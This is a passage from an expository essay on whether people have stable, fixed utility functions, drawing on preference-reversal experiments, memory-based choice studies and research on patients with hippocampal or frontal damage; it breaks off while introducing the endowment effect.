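# Would People Choose Differently with Perfect Memory and Effortless Calculation? Stable Preferences and the Fixed Utility Function

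## What it means to have a stable preference

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a ranking of options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee when both are available. Economists commonly express such a ranking as a utility function, which assigns a higher number to the preferred option, and predict that a person will choose the option with the highest number. The prediction carries over from one day to the next only if the utility function is fixed, meaning that it stays the same across occasions, wordings and sets of options. Real people choose with incomplete memories and limited effort, and their choices shift. Whether a stable ranking underlies those choices is an old question. It can be framed as what a person would choose with perfect recall (every relevant past experience available, undistorted, at the moment of choice) and the ability to work out which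 option is better instantly and without effort.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Much of the doubt about fixed utility functions goes back to an experiment by two psychologists, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safer bet, likely to win a modest sum, and a long shot at a larger prize. The two had nearly the same expected value, which is a bet's average payoff, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would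 rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

Someone who would rather play the safer bet should want more money for giving it up than for giving up the long shot. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference does not explain these reversals. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 where their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 where their prices agreed with it.

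Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more versions. One asked for the highest price a person would pay to play each bet. The other used real money, a roulette wheel and long individual instruction, and the 14 students in it went through every pair and every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. The pricing rule in that version rewarded honesty: the wheel produced a random offer, and the student sold the bet if the offer matched or beat the stated price and played the bet if it did not. The proportions that the two psychologists published give these rates of contradiction:

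| Version | Participants | Of choices of the safer bet, share with the long shot priced higher | Of choices of the long shot, share with the safer bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how a person with such a pattern can lose points. One student had chosen, three times in a row, a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 each time and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. At his final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, trade him the safer bet, which he prefers, for the long shot, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. The experimenter would have both bets again and 150 of his points, and could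 repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The student told his interviewer that he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Of the 11 students the experimenters interviewed this way, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

Economists had reason to hope the effect was an artefact. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments with the stated aim of discrediting the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts that they drew up thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. They raised the incentives, controlled for income and task order, let people declare themselves indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made participants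 behave oddly. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more frequent when money was at stake. Grether and Plott concluded that the result challenged more than a single axiom, since it suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even very simple choices.

### Utility, transitivity and chance error

The reversals are judged against two formal requirements, that a person's ranking of options be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, no utility function can represent the ranking. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, for example, A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

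Economists cannot observe a person's ranking of options directly, so they infer it from choices and call it revealed preference. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) set out the basic consistency test in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. A person who chooses *p* over *q* from one menu must not choose *q* from any other menu that also contains *p*.

For gambles, standard theory adds expected utility: the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, summed over the prizes. If *u* is a person's utility for money, the safer bet in the pair above is worth 0.99*u*(4) + 0.01*u*(−1), and the long shot is worth 0.33*u*(16) + 0.67*u*(−2). A cautious person will favour the first and a thrill-seeker the second, and the theory permits both. It does not permit one *u* for choosing and another for setting a selling price. (Buying prices leave a loophole,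 as Lichtenstein and Slovic concede. Paying for a bet changes the sums at stake, so a suitably bent curve could produce a reversal. But reversals were more common with selling prices, where no such curve will do.)

Most preference reversals are compatible with a transitive ranking of choices, but not with the assumption that choosing and pricing measure the same ranking. In a reversal, a person chooses a safer bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. If the person values each bet the same as its price, these preferences are circular, because the safer bet ranks above the long shot in the choice and below it in price. Slovic describes how he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for circularity. They took a sum of cash between a person's two prices and had the person choose between the cash and each bet. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, the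 choices were consistent with each other but not with the prices. Nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from an inflated price for the long shot alone, with people naming a high price for it and then choosing a smaller sum of cash over it.

Chance is a simpler suspect. A random utility model gives a person steady utilities but lets chance error enter each choice, so that close calls go either way. In its commonest form the rule is

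P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

where the left side is the probability of choosing A, and *s* is a positive number that sets the size of the error. Equal utilities give a probability of one half whatever *s* is. Suppose that A is better by one point. The person then picks A about 99% of the time if *s* is 0.2, 73% of the time if *s* is 1, and 55% of the time if *s* is 5. As *s* shrinks towards zero the better option always wins, and as *s* grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Only the gap in utility divided by *s* matters, which is one reason why inferring utility from behaviour is difficult. The rule also means that a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed taste. With *s* at 1, a person who faces that one-point gap twice will give the same answer both times on only about 61% of occasions.

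Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random error could account for their results. They assumed that a person truly prefers the safer bet with the same probability *p* in both tasks, but that choosing and pricing can have different error rates. Their data implied values of *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments. No probability can produce these values, because *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. And if *p* were one half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, whereas in the first experiment people chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all responses, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Random error alone therefore cannot explain the results, though it may be part of the explanation. Collins and James (2015) argue that error and the method of response together explain the reversals.

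### Stable, constructed or discovered

One way to explain shifting choices is to assume that tastes stay constant and look for the cause in people's circumstances. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) is the best-known defence of this approach. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", and the two economists took it to imply that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

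Stigler and Becker treat people as producers. A listener wants music appreciation rather than concert tickets as such, and produces it from time, tickets and a skill built up by earlier listening. If an hour of listening yields one unit of appreciation for a novice and two for someone with a few years' practice, the experienced listener needs half as much time per unit and so consumes more of it, although the utility function over appreciation and everything else has not changed. Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way, as something that makes a product seem to deliver more of what the buyer already wanted. Habit, on their account, saves people from gathering and analysing information afresh for each decision.

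They defended this claim as productive rather than directly provable. An economist who can explain any failed prediction by a change in taste has "endless degrees of freedom", while one who must find a change in price or income is bound by the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The claim that tastes are alike across people seems weaker than the claim that they are stable over time. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that borrowed the title and randomly changed people's opportunities, found considerable differences in preferences between individuals at a single point in time, though each person's tastes could still be stable.

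The gambling reversals are hard to explain with this approach, since the prizes and the student's income are the same in both tasks. Its best explanation is probably that pricing a gamble carefully takes effort, so a shortcut may be worth an occasional contradiction. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the shortcuts might be fairly efficient in a world not designed to exploit them.

Slovic concluded instead that people construct preferences, working them out when they meet a question rather than recalling ones they already have. On this view, a student pricing a long shot starts from the obvious figure, the amount to win, and adjusts it down too little. Choosing between two bets suggests no such starting point, so other features matter more. The experiment with buying prices supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the ratio between the two winning amounts correlated 0.55 with the number of people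 who priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all (−0.03) with the number who chose the safer bet. The difference between the possible losses correlated 0.82 with choices and had no comparable effect on prices. Slovic also reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

The pattern also appears outside gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to attribute this difference simply to miscalculation by one group, because people who know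 the cost per life must still decide how much a life should count against the money. If they decide this only when asked, effortless calculation may leave their answers just as dependent on the wording. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it may not hold for a choice between tea and coffee.

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit the reversals, later proposed a position between these two. His discovered preference hypothesis, presented in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through reflection and practice. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, write that if this is so, people's choices should be inconsistent in unfamiliar tasks and become stable with enough practice, and they describe the evidence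 as mixed. If the hypothesis is right, many of the anomalies are mistakes in reporting a preference and do not contradict standard theory. Braga and Starmer (2005) consider this reading in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*.

Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found the usual reversals in the first round of an auction. Slovic reports that they, like another team before them, eventually eliminated the effect in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But such markets may train people to give consistent answers rather than help them find a preference they already had.

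Dohmen and Gerasimou avoided that difficulty by giving no feedback. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, and let them put off a decision at a small expected cost. By the last round, 57.5% of participants chose as if they were maximising some utility function and 40% as if they were maximising expected utility, both nearly twice the first-round figures. Since nobody had learned anything new about the lotteries, the most likely explanation is that people had thought their choices through further. Someone who believes preferences are constructed could reply that participants made up a rule in the early rounds and then stuck to it, and the data do not rule this out. Practice also did not work for everyone, since more than two-fifths of participants still failed the weaker standard in the last round.

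Practice also helps only with options that people keep trying. *Preference Discovery*, a theoretical paper built on Plott's idea, shows how a mistaken ranking can last a lifetime. Someone who overrates a dish will order it and discover the mistake, but someone who underrates it never orders it, so they don't discover theirs.

### Four reasons why a choice may change

A person who faces the same two options twice may choose differently for several reasons. Their tastes, and therefore their utilities, may have changed. They may have remembered different information about the options, or stopped calculating early on one occasion and left out something they care about. Chance error may also have decided a close choice. Perfect memory would remove the differences in recall, and effortless calculation would let the person finish calculating each time. Neither would stop tastes from changing or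 necessarily prevent every chance error, such as a slip of the hand or a lapse of attention. The constructed view complicates this account because it holds that working out an answer partly determines what a person's tastes are.

Memory and calculation can also pull in opposite directions, as a small invented example shows. A diner has been to two restaurants ten times each and cares only about the average quality of the meals, less the trouble of getting there. Restaurant A scored 6 on all ten visits. Restaurant B scored 8 on seven visits and 3 on the other three, a mean of 6.5, but reaching it costs one extra point in travel. The diner remembers A accurately. For B there are four possibilities:

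| What the diner recalls of B | Travel ignored | Travel counted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three bad visits | B is worth 3: choose A | B is worth 2: choose A |
| All ten visits | B is worth 6.5: choose B | B is worth 5.5: choose A |

A diner who remembers only the bad visits to B and ignores travel picks A. If the diner remembers every visit but still ignores travel, they pick B. If they also include travel in the calculation, they pick A again. Removing only the memory limit therefore moves the diner away from the choice they would make with neither limit. So an experiment that improves only people's memories and finds that their choices change does not show what they would choose with no limits.

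A choice is improvable if someone with the same aims and information but faultless calculation would choose differently. The choice of B in the lower left cell is improvable. The diner in the upper left cell, whose memory is badly distorted, is right by luck to choose A. Faultless calculation from the same three visits would also lead to A, so that choice is not improvable.

Once chance error is added, better information can make the diner less consistent from one evening to the next. If *s* is 0.5 in the random utility rule, the diner who remembers only the bad visits and ignores the travel sees a gap of three points and picks A more than 99% of the time. The diner who remembers everything and counts the travel sees a gap of half a point and picks A only 73% of the time. Steady behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a preference would survive perfect recall and effortless calculation.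 We would expect a well-informed person with a fixed utility function to waver somewhat between two options that are nearly as good as each other.

### Rescuing a fixed function by redescribing the options

Anyone free to define the options can reconcile any pattern of choices with a fixed utility function. The student who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher is consistent if "the long shot when choosing" and "the long shot when pricing" count as different options, because each can have its own utility. The same method works for circular choices. If someone takes A over B, B over C and C over A, then "A when C is the alternative" can rank lower than "A when B is the alternative".

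Letting utilities vary with context makes choices harder to predict. Ten options in three contexts need thirty utilities instead of ten, and a person's choices in one context don't help predict their choices in the other two. If every occasion counts as a separate context, the function can fit any sequence of choices, so it can't be used to predict them.

Some redescriptions are sound. Travel belongs in the description of restaurant B because the diner cares about it, and including it yields a testable prediction that a diner with perfect recall would start to prefer B if it moved next door. Stigler and Becker tried to make their own redescriptions testable in this way by tying them to prices and incomes, but they only partly succeeded. The listener's stock of musical skill and the buyer's beliefs about an advertised product (which they allow to be mistaken) are hard to observe. Unless someone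 measures them independently, they can be used to explain away an awkward result as easily as a change of taste can.

A test of the fixed utility function has to define the options by what they actually give the person, and keep those definitions constant while recall or effort varies. Redefining the options is especially tempting when memory is involved. If we described a forgetful diner as choosing between restaurant A and "B as remembered tonight", the diner would be consistent every evening, whatever came to mind. But we could not then ask what the same person would choose between the same restaurants with a better memory.

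## Choosing when memory fails: hidden snacks and damage to the hippocampus

In a laboratory, psychologists can put people in much the same position as the imaginary diner who remembers only the bad visits to restaurant B. They show people some snacks, then hide the snacks and ask people to choose from memory. Gluth, Sommer and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Connectivity between Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Controls Preferential Choices from Memory*, found that people tend to choose the snacks they can remember and reject those snacks only if they are very unattractive.

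### The remember-and-decide task

Gluth's group has used the same task in a series of experiments. In one of the larger ones, Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth analysed data from 90 participants (*Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions*, 2018). Kraemer, Fontanesi and colleagues reused the data and describe the preparation (*Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions*, 2020). Participants fasted for four hours and then rated how much they liked each of 48 snacks. To reward honest ratings, the experimenters picked two snacks at random at the end and gave each participant the one he or she had rated higher.

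The participants then went through 24 rounds, each with four phases. In the encoding phase, they saw six empty squares on a screen. One square after another lit up and showed a snack, and they tried to remember which snack was where. In the distraction phase, they did a number task that kept them from rehearsing the positions. In the decision phase, two of the squares lit up without showing their snacks, and the participants chose between the snacks that belonged there. In the recall phase, after several such choices, they tried to name the snack at each position and rated how strongly they remembered it.

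The recall phase lets the experimenters sort the choices by which snacks the person remembered. People who remembered both snacks mostly took the one they had rated higher, with the usual random errors when the ratings were close. When they remembered neither, they had to guess. If forgetting had nothing to do with liking, an unbiased person should be indifferent between a forgotten snack and a remembered one of average rating. Participants instead preferred the remembered snack, even when its rating was somewhat below average. Gluth's group calls this the memory bias. The effect was fairly large (0.78 standard deviations among the 64 participants who met criteria set in advance), and it also held among all 90.

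One group in the 2015 experiment could see the snacks while choosing. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* (Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues, 2022) reports that these participants could not name every snack in the recall phase, but had not favoured the ones they could name. Their choices are the closest laboratory test of restoring recall, and suggest that the bias disappears when the missing information comes back. They also make it unlikely that people recall some snacks because those snacks are better in a way the ratings missed, since this group should then have favoured them too.

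Seeing a chocolate bar tells someone which bar is on offer, but it does not bring back the earlier times they ate one, as perfect recall would. The experiment compared different people, so it does not show the same person changing their mind once the snacks reappeared.

Li, Bainbridge and Bakkour (2022), in *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions*, found that nearly everyone remembers certain foods and forgets certain others. When they paired foods that a person valued equally, people did not choose the memorable food more often, contrary to the researchers' prediction, whether they saw pictures or words. So being easy to remember does not seem to make an option attractive. The bias appears when someone has to choose and cannot recall one of the options.

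Forgetting also makes choices noisier. Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues report that in an eye-tracking version of the task, people followed their own ratings less closely when they chose from memory than when they could see the snacks. In the random utility model, choosing from memory increases the random error as well as biasing the choice.

Outside the laboratory, people often have to think of the options themselves, and they can't choose one they don't remember. Researchers asked one group to name their favourite fast food, fruit, sneakers and salad dressings, and asked a second group to choose from a menu. *How Imperfect Memory Causes Poor Choices*, in Neuroscience News, reports that people often named items that came to mind more easily, such as McDonald's, instead of the ones they liked best. A utility function inferred from answers to the open question would therefore overstate how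 much people like McDonald's.

### Error or sensible inference

A person who forgets a snack might reason that it can't have been very good. Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth tested this by asking participants afterwards how often they had recalled each snack. Participants gave higher estimates for snacks they liked more, and those whose estimates rose more steeply with liking tended to have a stronger memory bias. The correlation was 0.36, or 0.45 among all 90 participants.

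The belief was partly true. People did recall well-liked snacks more often, and the snacks they forgot were rated 0.11 standard deviations below the mean on average. Someone who calculated perfectly but had forgotten a snack would therefore assume it was slightly worse than average. When Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth allowed for this, using each person's own average rating for forgotten snacks, the bias shrank by only about 7%, so people were marking down forgotten snacks far too much.

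The bias was stronger, though, in people whose memory really did favour the snacks they liked (a correlation of 0.57), and had almost no relation to how far people exaggerated that tendency (0.09). So participants seem to have relied on forgetting as a clue roughly in proportion to how good a clue it was for them, but still relied on it too much. The clue may be better in ordinary life than in a grid of squares. *What I Like Is What I Remember* presents evidence that desirability affects what comes to mind more strongly when people are choosing than when they are recalling a list. If so, a restaurant that someone fails to think of at dinner time is more likely to be a poor option than a snack they lost track of on a screen.

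Dislike of uncertainty explains some of the rest. A forgotten snack could be a favourite or something the person can't stand, while they know how much they like the remembered one. People who choose between gambles are usually less willing to accept uncertainty about gains than about losses, so Gluth's group predicted a weaker memory bias when the hidden items were unpleasant. They ran the task with sums of money to win or lose, and again with pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues report that the bias was weaker for losses of money and for unpleasant pictures.

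Whether the bias is an error depends on what the person wants. Someone who dislikes not knowing what they will get can reasonably choose a mediocre snack they remember. Someone who calculated perfectly but had the same dislike and the same patchy memory would make the same choice. Perfect recall would often change it, because it would remove the uncertainty. A choice can therefore be reasonable given what the person remembers and still be a bad guide to which snack they prefer.

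Kraemer, Fontanesi and colleagues asked how people arrive at these choices. On a single-process account, people always compare the remembered snack with an overly low stand-in value for the forgotten one. On a dual-process account, they sometimes follow a quick rule (take the one you remember) and sometimes compare the remembered snack carefully with the true average. The two accounts predict almost the same choices but different response times. People are slowest when a comparison is close, so the dual-process account predicts the slowest choices when the remembered snack is exactly average, while the single-process account predicts them when it matches the stand-in, somewhere below average. The response times for 8,031 choices supported the single-process account.

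In its simplest form, that process is the random utility rule with one number replaced:

P(remembered snack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V − r) / s))

Here V is the value of the remembered snack, r is the value that stands in for the forgotten one, and s is the size of the error. In an invented example, suppose an average snack has a value of 0, r is −0.5 and s is 0.5. The person then picks the remembered snack 73% of the time if it is average and 60% of the time if its value is −0.3. The forgotten snack becomes the more likely choice only when the remembered one's value is below −0.5.

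This is consistent with a fixed utility function. In the equation, forgetting a snack replaces its utility with a poor guess, and seeing the snack restores the real utility. How much the person likes each snack stays the same throughout. An observer who knew what the person had forgotten could correct for the guess and recover a single ranking.

False memories are harder to correct for, because the person doesn't know anything is missing. In *Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making*, Vaidya, Castillo and colleagues (2025) showed people 256 photographs, each in one corner of a grid. Later, each corner stood for a chance of winning (10%, 40%, 60% or 90%). When people saw a photograph again, they could take a safe $2 or bet on winning $5. They bet more often on photographs that felt familiar, including some they had never seen. Someone who can't tell false familiarity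 from real familiarity may have no better policy, but with perfect recall they would bet differently.

People are also guided by more than they can report remembering. Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, showed participants sequences of numbers, asked them to recall as many as they could, and asked what they would pay for another draw from the same sequence. The prices reflected more than the numbers people recalled. Experiences that people can no longer recall may therefore already influence their choices, in which case restoring the memories would change those choices less than one might expect.

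People also do not retrieve everything they could. Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026), in *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, tracked people's eyes as they deliberated in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had learned something relevant, and where they looked influenced what they chose. A neural network trained on the task reproduced both the choices and the gaze by balancing the effort of retrieving a memory against the expected benefit. If people work similarly, memory and computational effort are hard to separate, because a person with an excellent memory may still stop searching it early to save effort.

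### Candy bars and hippocampal damage

Some patients have much larger and more lasting gaps in memory than forgetting a hidden snack, because disease has damaged the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need for recalling past events in detail. Gluth's brain scans had already linked the hippocampus to the memory bias. When people chose the snack they remembered better, activity in the hippocampus was more closely coupled with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that tracks how much people value things. But scans of healthy people can't show whether consistent choice depends on the hippocampus.

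Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, tested 31 epilepsy patients with hippocampal lesions, 30 patients whose epilepsy came from elsewhere in the brain, and 30 healthy people. The second group was included to control for the effects of seizures and medication. Everyone chose between pairs of candy bars, with both pictures in view. The 20 bars made 190 pairs, each shown once, and participants received the bar they had chosen from one pair picked at random. As a control task, they also said which of two numbers was larger.

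The 20 bars form 1,140 possible groups of three. Enkavi and colleagues counted the intransitive groups, in which a person chose A over B and B over C, but C over A.

| Group | People | Intransitive, candy bars (mean) | Intransitive, candy bars (median) | Intransitive, numbers (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal lesions | 31 | 6.07% | 4.56% | 0.50% |
| Lesions elsewhere | 30 | 3.37% | 2.72% | 1.00% |
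| Healthy | 30 | 2.75% | 2.94% | 0.14% |

On average, the patients with hippocampal lesions made about 69 circles each and the healthy participants about 31. The medians are closer together than the means, so a minority of very inconsistent patients accounts for part of the gap. The size of the damage seemed to matter. In 16 patients with damage on one side, Enkavi and colleagues measured the lesion by the difference in volume between the two hippocampi. Patients with a greater difference tended to make more intransitive choices (rank correlation 0.68).

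A rate of 6% is more substantial than it sounds, because a person who tossed a coin for every choice would make circles only 25% of the time. Three choices between three bars can turn out in eight ways, and only two of them are circles. Enkavi and colleagues simulated people whose utilities were part steady and part random, and increased the random part until the simulated choices matched the patients'. This happened when about 30% of each computed utility was random error. The rate of circles does not rise in proportion to the error, so patients who make about twice as many circles as healthy people do not necessarily have twice as much error.

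The patients with hippocampal lesions chose more slowly than the others, and in every group the slower choices were more likely to belong to a circle, so haste does not explain the result. Healthy people also don't seem to have been consistent merely because they remembered their earlier answers, since circles should then have become rarer as the session went on, and they did not. Groups of three whose choices were further apart in the session were more often intransitive, which might mean that a recent answer helps keep the next one consistent, but this pattern held equally for the patients.

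Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge that the control task is the study's weak point. Comparing two numbers is so easy that many participants made almost no mistakes. The patients' trouble choosing between candy bars could therefore reflect a general difficulty with hard decisions. The experimenters also had brain images for only some of the patients, and they assumed without checking that everyone knew all the candy bars.

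Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) used a better control in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*. They tested six patients with amnesia after damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue, and 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability. Participants chose between foods and also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow, a task whose difficulty the experimenters could adjust. The patients judged colours about as accurately and quickly as the healthy participants, even when the mixture was nearly even. When choosing between foods, they took almost twice as long as the healthy participants and were less consistent with their own earlier ratings. Six patients is a very small sample, but a general problem with hard decisions should have affected the colour judgements too.

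The patients still chose largely in line with their ratings, and the experiment used only foods that they fully recognised, so they still had preferences and were not guessing. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients kept trying to generate reasons for preferring one food, failed, and fell back on a coarser sense of how much they liked each. If that is right, detailed memories mainly help people choose between options they like about equally, and patients without those memories keep roughly the same ranking but apply it less reliably.

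### Variable preferences and circular preferences

Another possible explanation for the circles is that some patients have no ranking at all, and would prefer Rolo to Bounty, Bounty to Mars and Mars to Rolo however many times an experimenter asked. A ranking that varies can produce the same number of circles, so an experimenter has to offer the same pairs repeatedly to tell the two apart.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) did this in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. Earlier researchers had also linked damage to this frontal region, which tracks value, to circular choices. Thirteen people with such damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people chose between artworks, between chocolate brands and between gambles. Each category had five items, which made ten pairs, and everyone chose from each pair 15 times, usually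 over two days.

The test assumes that a person has a complete and transitive ranking at the moment of each choice, but that the ranking may be different at the next choice. This puts a limit on how often they can choose each option. For any three options x, y and z,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

where each P is the proportion of times the person chooses the first option over the second. The reason is simple. In any single transitive ranking, each of the three terms is either one or zero. If x is above y and y is above z, then x must be above z, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the first two statements is true, the sum can't exceed 1 either. A person who moves between rankings produces an average of such sums, and an average of numbers no greater than 1 is itself no greater than 1.

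Suppose someone picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 60% of the time. Their usual choices form a circle, but the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a shifting transitive ranking could explain them. If all three figures were 90%, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it.

None of the 13 people with ventromedial damage significantly broke the limit in any category. The few violations came from other participants, mostly healthy people choosing between gambles. Yet the people with ventromedial damage were more variable. Using a model of choices and response times, Yu and colleagues estimated variability at 0.12 for this group, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for people with other frontal damage. In a separate set of pairs seen only once, 9.93% of the ventromedial group's choices were circular, compared with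 5.71% for healthy people. So people can make more circular choices than usual even when every choice follows some transitive ranking.

Passing the test can rule out firmly circular preferences, but it can't show that someone has a lasting preference. With five items, only about 5% of all possible patterns of choice satisfy the limits, yet a person who tossed a coin for every pair would pass, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. Someone whose ranking changed from choice to choice could also pass, and such a ranking is not a fixed utility function. The stronger evidence for some stability is that the patients whose figures Yu and colleagues published usually chose their favourite items well over half the time.

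Enkavi and colleagues showed each pair only once, so nobody can apply the same test to their hippocampal patients. Variability is the more likely explanation for those patients too, because Bakkour's amnesic patients followed their own ratings. However, Bakkour and colleagues point out that ventromedial damage differs from hippocampal damage, in that people with ventromedial damage choose more randomly but without the long delays that amnesic patients show.

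Even healthy people might choose consistently partly because they remember their own answers. Yu and colleagues mention this as one way an intact frontal region could support consistency. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* raises a related possibility, that retrieving an item's value during a choice leaves it open to revision, so one choice affects the next valuation. Perfect recall of earlier choices could then make people consistent without a settled preference, much as practice might.

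### Patience and risk without memory

Some preferences seem to change little with amnesia. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which people choose between a small sum now and a larger one later. People with hippocampal damage are generally as willing to wait as healthy people, although they struggle to picture their own future. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage are more inclined to take the money now.

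The groups differ when experimenters first ask people to imagine spending the money, for example $42 at a theatre in two months' time. Healthy people then become more willing to wait, but hippocampal patients do not. The choices of people with intact memories therefore change with the context, even though the sums and dates stay the same. A better memory gives people more material for picturing an outcome, so a suggestion can influence them in more ways. *Links between autobiographical memory richness and temporal discounting in older adults* also found that, among 34 people aged 65 to 90, the amount of perceptual detail in their memories was related to how they traded money today against money later.

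Risk is harder to study in amnesia because most tasks require learning. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from several decks and must learn that the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall. Healthy people learn to avoid those decks, while people with ventromedial damage keep choosing them. McCormick and colleagues report that hippocampal patients developed no preference for any deck, even when there was no delay between draws. That looks like a failure to learn what the decks were worth, so it is little evidence of how much risk the patients would accept if they knew. Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues describe a more suggestive study, in which healthy people more often chose an option that always paid the same amount when memory for past events was weaker. This fits with the preference for remembered snacks.

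### People who remember almost every day

All of this evidence comes from taking memory away or giving back one small piece of it. The nearest human case to perfect recall is highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare condition in which people can say what they did on almost any date in their past, but nobody has tested how people with it choose. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of the condition, which researchers have identified in roughly a hundred people since 2006. The studies tested memory, attention, creativity, false memories and the ability to imagine the future, among other things, but none gave participants a set of options and checked whether their preferences were unusually consistent. Two studies from 2025 didn't test this either. *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior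 autobiographical memory* is about deliberate forgetting, and *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) examined how one man keeps unwanted memories out of mind.

Their memory is also less perfect than the name suggests. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues report that people with the condition are as prone to false memories as anyone else. They were also no better than others at predicting how they would feel about an election result, or at remembering those feelings three weeks and six months later. Someone deciding whether to go back to a restaurant needs to know how much they enjoyed it, and remembering the date and the menu only partly makes up for forgetting that. Many people with the condition also have obsessive tendencies, and as a group they tolerate ambiguity less well than others. If they turned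 out to choose very consistently, the reason might be a liking for order rather than better memory.

The remember-and-decide task would probably be the wrong way to test people with highly superior autobiographical memory, since their advantage is mostly confined to events in their own lives and may not extend to snacks in a grid. Using recent events would not help much either. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) asked people with and without the condition about days one week, one month, one year and ten years earlier. The two groups recalled equally many events from the week before, and the advantage appeared only at the longer intervals. A useful experiment would ask people with the condition to choose repeatedly between things they last experienced months or years ago, such as restaurants, holidays or films, and compare their choices with those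 of people who have mostly forgotten theirs.

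## The price of a mug and the order in which reasons come to mind

People can also forget some of their reasons for wanting an option even when it is in front of them. This may cause the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In the standard experiment, some participants receive a coffee mug and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, called choosers, look at the same kind of mug and say how much cash they would take instead of one. Owners typically ask for two to three times as much as choosers.

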